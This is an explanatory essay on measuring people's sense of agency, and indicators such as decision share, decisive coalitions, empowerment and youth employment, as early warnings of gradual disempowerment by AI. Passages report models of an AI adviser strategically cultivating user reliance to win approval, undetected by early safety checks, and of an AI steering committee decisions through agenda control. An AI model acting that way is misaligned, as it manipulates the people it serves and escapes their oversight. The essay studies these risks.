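# Measuring people's sense of agency as a warning sign of disempowerment by AI

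## What does it mean to use people's sense of agency as a warning sign?

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists mostly study it in the laboratory, with key presses and tones. A newer idea is to track it, along with related feelings of control, across workforces and populations as AI takes over tasks and decisions. The hope is that people would feel a loss of influence before anyone could measure it. This loss is called disempowerment, and it means that people's choices, individually or collectively, change outcomes less than they used to, whether or not people feel the difference.

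In a hypothetical case, a woman at a city council decides which small businesses get hardship grants. Sixty applications arrive each week, and there is money for ten. Her office brings in an AI system, which at first drafts a one-page summary of each application. She reads the summaries, checks a few against the files, and chooses. If asked that month how much control she has over her work, she would probably report more than before, because she no longer has to do the tedious part and has time to think. But she has lost a little control, because the summary determines which facts she sees first, and she no longer sees some facts at all.

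In the spring the system starts to rank the sixty applications. She reads the top twenty carefully and picks ten. She still signs every grant, and she would likely still describe herself as the one who decides. But she never opens the other forty files, so those applicants have no chance of persuading her. By autumn the system picks the ten, and she has two days to overturn any choice, which she does about twice a month. She may well report a drop in control at this point, but she may not, because she can still overturn the picks, they look sensible, and she goes home on time.

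With the ranking, she lost much of her influence, but her feeling of control fell only months later, if at all. Some external indicators (measures that do not depend on how people feel) would have done no better. For example, decision share, the fraction of decisions that humans make or could still change, would have stayed at 100 per cent all year because she could overturn every decision.

### Feeling in control and having influence

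People sometimes feel that they caused an event they had no part in, and sometimes cause an event without feeling responsible for it. A subjective measure, which is built from what people report about their own experience or situation, therefore needs to be checked against other evidence. It also needs to specify the level of control being measured, because "control" can refer to control over anything from a mouse click to a government.

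| Level | A question for the grants officer | What she could lose in fact |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Did I bring about that result? | Her click no longer changes what happens |
| Her tasks at work | How much say do I have over how I do my job? | The system sets the order, method and standard of the work |
| Her life | Do I control what happens to me? | Her income and options hang on choices she cannot affect |
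| Collective institutions | Can people like me change what the council does? | The council no longer needs residents enough to heed them |

Strictly, sense of agency concerns a single action. Researchers call a worker's say over which tasks to do, how, how hard and to what standard "task discretion". A general agency belief is a person's lasting belief, across situations, about how much they control their actions and the consequences. These three can change independently. The officer could lose most of her task discretion but feel more in charge of her life because she works shorter hours for the same pay. The businesses ranked below twentieth have lost a human reader, which a survey of council staff would not detect.

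People have less evidence about how much control they have at higher levels. Someone who presses a key learns within a fraction of a second whether it worked, while a voter sees one result every few years, and a single vote almost never decides it. So people's feelings of control are probably based on more evidence for clicks and tasks than for institutions, where the most serious worries about AI lie.

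### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its civilisation without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, according to the paper, because people steer them openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work, for example, has more reason to educate them and listen to them than one funded by oil. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most roles, competition will push companies and governments to use it, because those that don't will fall behind. As these systems come to need people less, they will have less incentive to look after them. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, since companies can use their economic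 power to lobby and shape opinion. Eventually, people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Parts of this argument suggest that people might not notice their disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form, "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, so that prosperity hides the shift. They also say that societies' dependence on human participation is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This makes surveys difficult, because people know that they can vote, but few think of being needed as a form of power, and they may not notice when they lose it.

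To monitor disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose external indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content created by humans, and the complexity of legislation. They do not suggest asking people how much influence they feel they have, so using sense of agency as an alarm adds to their argument and needs its own evidence.

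*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a related account, objects that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans lose power. Progress could stall, but the case for monitoring people's sense of agency does not depend on the worst outcome. Control of the grants office would have shifted in much the same way even if the AI system had never improved again.

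The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by independent experts, is more guarded. It treats autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires that people's values be their own and that they have the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on them. Agency in this sense is closer to actual influence than to a feeling. The report concludes that AI can affect people's cognitive skills, how they form beliefs and preferences, and how they make and act on decisions, with effects that vary by person and setting. In one clinical study it cites, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Losses of individual autonomy might add up across economic, political and social systems, but the report calls this "highly speculative" and adds that researchers lack methods for detecting such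 combined effects. Researchers also disagree about what autonomy means when people work with AI.

Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, described much the same gap in its preliminary report. The panel found that the path from individual use of AI to effects on society remains poorly understood, and that existing evidence consists of snapshots that do not show how effects accumulate over time. A survey repeated every year would at least show change over time, but it is an open question whether it would measure the right thing.

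### The early-warning claim

The claim has three parts that data could refute. As people lose actual influence to AI, a subjective measure of their agency falls. It falls before external indicators do, and because of that loss of influence.

Each part can fail by itself. If the grants officer's answers never change between winter and autumn, the measure has missed the event. If they change only after the council has cut her post, the measure gives no earlier warning than employment figures. If they drop in the spring because she dislikes her new manager, the drop is a false alarm, even though it comes when a real warning would. To rule that out, a researcher would have to compare her office with similar ones that had not brought in the system.

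The important measure of timing is lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. Suppose a loss of influence becomes hard to reverse in January 2030. A survey that gave a warning in January 2028 would have a lead time of 24 months, and an employment series that gave one in January 2029 would have a lead time of 12. The claim requires the survey to have the longer lead time, and it is useful in practice only if the extra year is enough time to act. A year might matter because, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, policymakers need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time that evidence exists.

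This arithmetic requires a date for the event, which a gradual process may not have. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open question. Researchers who want to test the claim now will need smaller losses with a known date, such as the week the ranking began.

There is decent reason to expect people to notice a loss of agency quickly, because they see changes in their own work that statisticians do not. The grants officer knows when she stopped opening the lower-ranked files, but labour statistics don't record the change because her title, hours and pay stayed the same. People can also describe this kind of change when asked. *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (The Star, 2026) reports on a Middlesex University survey of 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the US, in which six in ten said that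 AI "did most of the thinking". Participants reported less confidence in their own reasoning and a weaker sense that the ideas were theirs, though those who challenged the output or added their own research felt more confident and had a stronger sense of ownership. The findings are correlations, and they don't show how soon people notice such changes or whether they would have noticed without being asked.

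People's sense of agency may be an unreliable warning sign because a helpful system may feel empowering, and a very good one more so. The officer felt most in control just after the AI arrived. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants with more favourable attitudes toward AI were less likely to correct the errors, so they made less use of the control they had. The experiment measured attitudes, not sense of agency, but anyone who mistook contentment for control could easily have concluded that these participants were not disempowered.

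General questions about mood will not settle whether AI is disempowering people either. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* reports that 58% of 2,900 full-time UK workers were optimistic about AI at work, up from 56% a year earlier, and that 61% felt overwhelmed by the pace of its development. People could cite the same survey as evidence of empowerment or as a warning sign.

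### A first proposal, and how to read its numbers

In July 2026 a workplace researcher with a background in neuroscience and human resources proposed that "cognitive dependency" on AI might be an early, small-scale sign of gradual disempowerment. The researcher had surveyed 299 employees of UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools. The organisations were in technology, finance, professional services, healthcare, education and the public sector. The four questions on dependency covered, among other things, whether people felt confident in AI output after a brief review, deferred to it, and found it difficult to do tasks on their own. Daily users showed the strongest signs of dependency on all four.

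Sense of agency is linked to disempowerment through oversight. An employee who can no longer challenge the system's output may still be formally in charge of the decision, but their approval adds little. If this spread through courts, ministries or the media, institutions might find it easier to stop requiring human approval altogether. This last step is conjecture, and the researcher presents it as such.

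The researcher also acknowledges the survey's limits. Employees answered only once, so the survey cannot show that anyone changed. They described themselves, and nobody tested whether they could still do the work alone. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a "brief" review, and for some tasks a brief review is enough. The survey also does not establish that AI causes the dependency, because people who already found a task hard may have turned to AI more often. The researcher calls for experiments that follow people over time and measure what they do.

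Another difficulty is that this survey and a questionnaire about sense of agency could give opposite results for the same person at the same time. Confidence after a quick look counts toward dependency in this survey, but a confident worker would score as someone in control on the questionnaire.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. The dependency scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79. This statistic normally lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when people's answers to different questions are more strongly correlated. With four questions, 0.79 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.48 between pairs of questions, which most researchers would accept for a short scale. But alpha measures only consistency between questions. Testing whether people would give the same answers a month later requires asking them again.

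Validity is how well a scale measures what it is meant to measure. Answers to four questions can correlate because they all reflect dependence on AI, or because they all reflect a general gloom about technology or a willingness to admit to bad habits. Alpha could be just as high in each case, so a reliable scale may still measure the wrong thing.

The remaining terms describe how big a change is. Suppose 299 employees rate the statement "I decide how my work gets done" from 1 to 7, and their average is 5.0. The standard deviation expresses how far individual answers typically lie from the average; say it is 1.2 points. A year later a fresh sample of 299 averages 4.7. The effect size divides the change by the standard deviation:

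(4.7 − 5.0) / 1.2 = −0.25

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Dividing by the standard deviation lets them compare a 7-point scale with a 100-point one. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 standard deviations moves the average employee to about the 40th percentile of the previous year's answers. Even with no real change, the averages of two samples of this size would differ by chance, but by less than about 0.19 points 95 times in 100. A fall of 0.3 points would therefore stand out. A truly gradual loss of influence might lower the average by only 0.1 points a year, which would be too little to distinguish from chance by comparing one year with the next.

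## What do external indicators of human influence show, and what do they miss?

Counting decisions is the most direct way to track human influence without asking anyone how they feel. To calculate decision share, a researcher lists the decisions made in some domain over a month, counts those that a human made or could still have changed, and divides that count by the total.

The result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as human influence. In the grants office, decision share stayed at 100 per cent all year. If the researcher counted only the picks that the officer overturned, about two of 43 a month by autumn, the figure would be about 5 per cent. In the spring, when she read twenty of the sixty files each week, the share of applications that a human had read was 33 per cent. The result also depends on which decisions the researcher includes in the total. If the system starts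 sending reminder emails that nobody checks, and the researcher counts each email as a decision, decision share falls although nobody has lost any influence. Weighting decisions by the money at stake would help, but it is hard to say how many grants should count as much as one change to the eligibility rules.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research organisation RAND, recommends tracking trends in how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. An office could log all of these, but the override rate is ambiguous. The officer may leave 95 per cent of the picks alone because they are good or because she has stopped looking. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing this by sending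 overseers examples that they ought to flag. The council could slip in a few applications from businesses that closed years ago. A commenter on the post points out that such tests will mostly cover failures that are easy to anticipate. The tests would also miss a reviewer who can spot errors but keeps quiet about real ones for fear of liability.

A decision share of 100 per cent is not a sensible goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats meaningful agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, none of which requires supervising every action. By that standard, the council could keep its influence while letting the system pick all the grants, provided the council could still change the criteria and had someone who understood them well enough to do so.

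### Who can settle the outcome?

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) examines which groups can determine a decision. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one choice. A decisive coalition is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

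Suppose the council has a committee of five people decide the grants by majority vote. Any three members who agree can settle a decision, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three, and all ten consist entirely of humans. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three routes by which AI can reduce human agency, and each would change this committee differently.

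**Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer humans have a role in deciding. Decision share can miss this. If the council let the AI system decide 40 of every 100 applications alone, decision share would fall to 60 per cent. But if the council cut the committee from five people to three, decision share would stay at 100 per cent, because humans would still make every decision. Two former members would have no say, and two people could settle a grant that used to need three.

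**AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems join the deciders. If they take two of the five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human. The two systems might always vote together if they run on the same model. They would then need only one person's vote to win, while the three humans would have to be unanimous to beat them. Decision share would still be 100 per cent, because the humans could change any outcome by agreeing. If a third system joins, the AI members can settle any grant by themselves, so people can change the outcome only when the systems disagree. Decision share then falls to the percentage of decisions on which they disagree, but it stays at 100 per cent if the researcher counts every decision in which people voted.

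**AI agenda control** leaves all five seats to humans, but an AI system chooses the options they see. Suppose there is one grant left and three businesses want it. Two members prefer the bakery to the garage and the garage to the florist. Two others rank the garage first, the florist second and the bakery last. The fifth prefers the florist, then the bakery, then the garage. The system shortlists two businesses, and the committee votes:

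| Shortlist | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery and garage | 3–2 | Bakery |
| Garage and florist | 4–1 | Garage |
| Florist and bakery | 3–2 | Florist |

The system can therefore give the grant to any of the three without casting a vote. It has this much power because the majority's preferences form a cycle. Even without a cycle, it could keep the committee's favourite off the list.

So a decision-share count would detect disenfranchisement once no human was left on a decision, and enfranchisement, at best, once the AI members could outvote the people. It would never detect agenda control. Counting coalitions on the final vote would miss it too, since any three members can still choose between the two shortlisted businesses. An auditor would have to compare the shortlist with the full list of applicants. That is possible in a grants office, but there may be no full list where an AI system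 drafts the options itself, as it might for a new housing policy. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" and says that losing agency might feel like a convenience or a relief. If that is right, a survey could also miss this route.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. But a committee that requires unanimity already has only one minimal coalition, made up of all its members, and if they are all human, humans have lost nothing to AI. The number of coalitions is therefore informative only if we also know who their members are. Most workplaces also lack written voting rules that could be used to list the coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human membership of decisive coalitions over time and test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. RAND is now developing "agency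 audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decisions.

### Formal measures of influence

Another approach is to measure how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Researchers on artificial agents call this empowerment, and they define it using mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action and S is the later state of the world. H(S) is the uncertainty about S when the action is unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when it is known. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

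Imagine a woman with four buttons that each light a lamp of a different colour. She presses them equally often. An observer who doesn't know which button she pressed faces four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the button removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Then someone installs an AI system between the buttons and the lamps.

| What happens when she presses a button | Empowerment |
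|---|---|
| Each button lights its own lamp | 2 bits |
| Two of the buttons now light the same lamp | 1.5 bits |
| Half the time, the system ignores her and lights a lamp at random | 0.45 bits |
| All four buttons light the same lamp | 0 bits |

When the system ignores half her presses, she loses more than three-quarters of her empowerment, but all four lamps still light equally often, so anyone who looked only at the lamps would not notice the loss.

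*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to bystanders, people who share an environment with an AI assistant's user. For example, an assistant that books scarce meeting rooms for a manager leaves other staff with fewer times at which they can meet. The researchers built grid worlds containing a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The forty applicants whose files the officer no longer opens are in a similar position to the bystander,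 because the ranking helps her at their expense.

Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment from what a person actually does, so a woman with four working buttons that control lamps scores zero if she always presses the red one. An older definition avoids this by taking the maximum over all the ways she could act, but it would give a high score to someone who has no idea what the buttons do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that a person is not particularly empowered if an AI system hands them a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. Neither definition accounts for whether the lamps matter to the person.

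Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, takes the person's goals into account. The paper models an AI system that can only give advice, which a person is free to ignore. The person follows it in some fraction of cases, and that fraction can grow with use. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The disempowerment index is

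Dis(t) = V_alone(start) − E[V(t)]

V_alone(start) is the value the person could have secured from the start without an adviser, judged by their original goals. E[V(t)] is the average value they can now expect, given how much they rely on the advice and what it has already changed.

Suppose the woman wants the red lamp, which is worth 1 point a round to her, and the others are worth nothing. Alone she gets 1 point every round. If she follows the advice in 30 per cent of rounds and it always points to another button, she averages 0.7, and the index is 0.3 points a round. If the advice always points to red, the index is zero, even if she follows it every time. Oberman therefore also calculates the score she could guarantee herself whatever the adviser said. For someone who always follows the advice, that score is zero, however good the advice has been so far. This second quantity is probably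 more useful as an early warning, because it falls before the adviser gives any bad advice.

The paper also shows when an adviser rewarded for approval would benefit from making people reliant. Doing so lowers its approval slightly at first, but reliant users approve more readily later. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance if its memory is wiped after 16 rounds, but not if it is wiped after 15. With no wipe, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time. A safety check on the first day would find no problem. Wiping the memory would also not undo past harm, such as the loss of the red lamp if the woman had already given it away on the system's advice.

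Neither measure is ready for use in a real office. Yang and colleagues studied simulated people who never adapt to the assistant, and Oberman assumes a person either obeys the advice completely or ignores it. Computing empowerment exactly is also infeasible in complex environments. As a rough substitute, the council could withhold the ranking in randomly chosen weeks and see how much the officer's picks change. Other researchers have looked for deference in logs of people's conversations with AI.

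### Labour statistics in 2026

One advantage of employment data is that they already exist. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take on their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

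Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Young people fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

In France, the clearest change was also in hiring, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that since November 2022, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

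Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. The American study counts people in jobs, while the main French figure counts new permanent contracts. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees and normally hires 25 and loses 25 each year. If hiring falls by 28% to 18, but only 19 people leave, the firm still has 99. So hiring can fall steeply while employment stays nearly steady, at least for a while.

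Estimates of AI's effect on employment also depend on what happened in jobs less exposed to AI. In the US, employment of young people in less exposed occupations grew, which makes the decline in exposed ones stand out. In France and Canada, hiring fell in less exposed jobs as well, so something other than AI was probably reducing hiring in both groups, and researchers can attribute only the additional fall in exposed jobs to AI. Even that attribution is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the original American result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between more and less exposed occupations remains when they control for occupations' exposure to interest rate rises, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked.

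Other problems are harder to dismiss. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks when the researchers control for education. Some of it also opened before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. That seems right, because although young Americans in exposed occupations have fallen behind, nobody yet knows how much of this is due to AI.

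Payroll data arrive quickly. The researchers published figures for June 2026 in August, and in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* they promise monthly updates. Detecting the gap took much longer. They first reported it in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, because a gap has to grow quite large before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary fluctuations. Estimating AI's overall effect takes longer still. In June 2026, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine it, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption remained modest. Faster publication would do little to shorten these delays. This evidence does not show whether workers would have reported a change sooner.

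Even perfect employment data would not show when people keep their jobs but lose influence, as the grants officer did. All five committee members keep their seats when an AI system takes over the shortlist. Employers may have good reasons to keep such people, such as a law that requires a human signature or customers who want someone to complain to. Pay data may not show the change either, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted through employment rather than base pay. Employment can also fall while the remaining workers gain influence, for example when a firm stops hiring juniors and gives its senior staff AI tools and more responsibility. A survey of that firm's staff might show a rise in the average sense of control because it would leave out the people the firm never hired.

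### Adoption figures

Governments and companies often track how many people or firms use AI. Drawing on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. Such a survey would count the grants office as a user both in winter, when the system saved the officer tedious work, and in autumn, when it chose the grants.

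The main objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* is that many proposed indicators fail to distinguish empowering from disempowering uses of AI. The post argues that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense, and many people would welcome the change. An adoption figure would count a programmer who directs the system closely and builds things they couldn't build before the same as one who accepts code they couldn't explain or repair.

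More detailed usage data can improve on counting users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a classification of real queries to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those in which it mostly complements their work. They found that the decline in young people's employment was concentrated in the automating occupations, while employment was flat or rising where use was complementary. But complementary use is not necessarily empowering. The ranking in the grants office could be counted as complementing the officer's work, although it took away most of her influence.

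The LessWrong post proposes supplementing adoption figures with social science research, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular sector or for a particular purpose. It also suggests checking whether people can predict important features of what a system will do. By its account, an artist who can realise a particular vision is more empowered than one who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. The council could ask the officer to guess the system's ten picks before she sees them. The post also lists people's own reports as a sign of disempowerment, but offers no evidence that they are accurate.

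AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make*, a proposal from an early-stage research project, would combine several of these sources. A focus group would first sort decisions into types such as filtering, ranking and recommendation. Participants would then share their interactions with AI and fill in a short questionnaire each day, so that researchers could estimate how often people give up their oversight, their ability to decide without AI, or their real impact on outcomes. It makes sense to measure impact separately, because people can make a decision entirely by themselves and still change nothing. The design is weak on impact, though, because chat logs and questionnaire answers may contain little about what happened after a decision.

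Interviews share some of that weakness, but they can reveal changes that adoption figures would not. An interviewer who asked the grants officer in the spring to describe an ordinary Tuesday would probably have learned that she no longer opened forty of the sixty files. Interviewing the forty applicants would have revealed much less, because a rejection letter looks the same whether or not anyone has read the application.

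## How is the sense of agency measured?

The simplest way to measure someone's sense of agency is to ask them. In a typical experiment, a person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and rates how much control they had over it, how sure they are that they caused it, or how responsible they feel for it. A rating takes seconds, and researchers can ask for one about a tone in an experiment or a decision at work, such as awarding a grant. But a person's answers about the same event can differ depending on which question they are asked. In the autumn, the grants officer might feel fully responsible for a grant because she signed it, but still say she had little control over who received it.

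Ratings also reflect things other than agency. They can vary with a person's alertness and the demands of the task, according to *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* (2026). The officer may report less control late on a Friday than on a Monday morning, even though her job is the same. Some psychologists have therefore looked for a measure that does not require people to judge their own agency.

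### Intentional binding

When a person presses a key and a tone follows, the two events seem closer together than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, called this effect intentional binding. Their nine participants watched a hand go round a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). They pressed a key whenever they chose, and a tone sounded 250 ms later. In some blocks of trials they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key, and in others where it had been when they heard the tone.

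Suppose a participant who makes the average errors presses the key as the hand reaches 30. The tone sounds 250 ms later, when the hand is just short of 36. If the researcher asks about the tone, the participant will place it 31 ms too early, at about 35. If the researcher asks about the key press, the participant will place it 21 ms too late, at about 30.5. By these reports, the tone came only 198 ms after the press (250 − 31 − 21).

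People also misjudge events that happen alone, so the researchers subtracted those errors:

| Event | Average error when it happened alone | Average error when the tone followed the press | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 6 ms late | 21 ms late | 15 ms later |
| Tone | 15 ms late | 31 ms early | 46 ms earlier |

The press and the tone seemed 61 ms closer together. The researchers also used magnetic pulses to the brain to make participants' hands twitch, and played the tone 250 ms after each pulse. The twitch and the tone seemed 58 ms further apart. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds an action to its effect only when the person intended the action. If so, binding might reveal a loss of agency that people do not report.

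This measure would be hard to use outside a laboratory, though. Judgements of the press and the tone typically varied by 60 or 70 ms from one trial to the next, which is as large as the effect, so the researchers ran 40 trials in each condition. Estimating one person's binding takes four conditions, or 160 trials, and the result would still be uncertain by roughly 40 ms either way. The effect also shrinks as the delay grows, and the grants officer learns the results of her choices months later. In a second experiment with twelve students, the tone seemed 97 ms early when it came 250 ms after the press, but only 11 ms early when it came after 650 ms.

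A more basic objection is that binding may have little to do with intention. The brain might perceive any two events as closer together in time if they seem to be cause and effect. Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues tested this in virtual reality (*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, 2019). Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself, and then estimated how long the tone took to follow. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, even though they reported more agency over their own presses.

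Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. They suspected that Suzuki's participants had drifted toward mid-range estimates because short and long intervals came in random order, which would hide differences between conditions. So in their first experiment, with 26 people, they grouped trials by interval. The intervals averaged 467 ms. Participants estimated 271 ms on average after pressing the button themselves, 308 ms when it moved by itself and 335 ms when they watched the virtual hand. But binding was also stronger for people's own presses when the researchers returned to a random order, so the drift probably does not explain why the two teams' results differ.

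*No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared voluntary movements with passive ones, in which the participant's body moved without their choosing it. Intervals seemed no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but they seemed shorter after both than after an outside event such as a sound.

These two results may be compatible. Wiesing and Zimmermann's participants felt their own arm move when they pressed the button, but not when they watched the virtual hand. Feeling the movement, rather than intending it, could have produced the extra binding. The twitch experiment seems to count against this, because binding reversed even though participants felt the twitch. But the review *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that causal inference explains that result better than intention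 does, presumably because people have no reason to think that a twitch caused a tone. It adds that when researchers have found an effect of intention, it was rather small.

Binding is also a poor predictor of how much agency people report. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) compared binding with ratings of agency in six conditions and found a significant correlation in only one. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether the two methods measure the same experience.

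De Azevedo, Buehner and Cravo (2023) point out that an effect can be reliable in experiments but unreliable as a measure of how people differ. If everyone's true binding lay between 55 and 65 ms, almost any experiment would find the effect, but a measurement error of 40 ms would make it impossible to tell who had more of it. This would matter less for monitoring, which relies on the average of a large group. The dispute over what binding measures matters more, because if binding reflects perceived causation, it could stay the same while people lost their say over what happens.

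### The Sense of Agency Scale

Binding and single ratings measure people's sense of agency over particular events. In *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) set out to measure people's general beliefs about their agency. They wrote 36 statements and tested them on 236 students in Israel. They kept 13, then dropped two more and gave the remaining 11 to 408 members of an Israeli online panel. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

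The researchers used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They expected one group but found two. The first measures a sense of positive agency, or feeling in control of one's body, mind and surroundings. The second measures a sense of negative agency, which is closer to feeling helpless. If the two were opposites, people's scores on them would correlate at nearly −1. The correlation was −0.39 among the students and −0.38 in the panel, so a person can feel in control and rather helpless at once.

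Here is how the grants officer might answer in the autumn:

| Statement | Subscale | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| I am in full control of what I do | Positive | 5 |
| The decision whether and when to act is within my hands | Positive | 4 |
| I am completely responsible for everything that results from my actions | Positive | 6 |
| Things I do are subject only to my free will | Positive | 5 |
| My behavior is planned by me from the very beginning to the very end | Positive | 4 |
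| My actions just happen without my intention | Negative | 1 |
| Nothing I do is actually voluntary | Negative | 2 |
| I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else | Negative | 4 |
| The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me | Negative | 2 |
| While I am in action, I feel like I am a remote controlled robot | Negative | 3 |
| My movements are automatic – my body simply makes them | Negative | 3 |

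Her positive score is the average of the first five answers, 4.8, and her negative score is the average of the other six, 2.5. The 517 German speakers in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (2023) averaged 5.29 on the positive subscale, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The researchers removed the statement about automatic movements from the negative subscale. On the remaining statements, the German speakers averaged 1.95, with a standard deviation of 1.01, and the officer scores 2.4. She is therefore about half a standard deviation below their average on positive agency and slightly less than half above it on negative agency.

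Few of the statements fit what happened to her. Her movements are no more automatic than before, and she would be right to say that she acts voluntarily. She lost the chance to be persuaded by forty applicants a week, which no statement covers. The negative subscale has the same problem. Its low average shows that most people firmly reject the idea that they are remote-controlled robots, and they would probably still reject it after an AI system started ranking their files.

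Tapal and colleagues also checked whether the scale merely duplicates older ones. These are some of the correlations they found in the panel:

| Related belief | Positive agency | Negative agency |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces decide what I get | −0.35 | 0.33 |
| I am willing to make an effort to reach goals | 0.43 | −0.31 |
| People have free will | 0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fate decides what happens | −0.07 | 0.35 |

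The correlations are modest, which suggests that the scale measures something distinct. But it could still raise a false alarm. Positive agency correlates most strongly with belief in free will, so scores might fall if a popular book persuaded many people that free will is an illusion. Negative agency correlates with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, at 0.35, so a change in a population's mental health might also affect scores.

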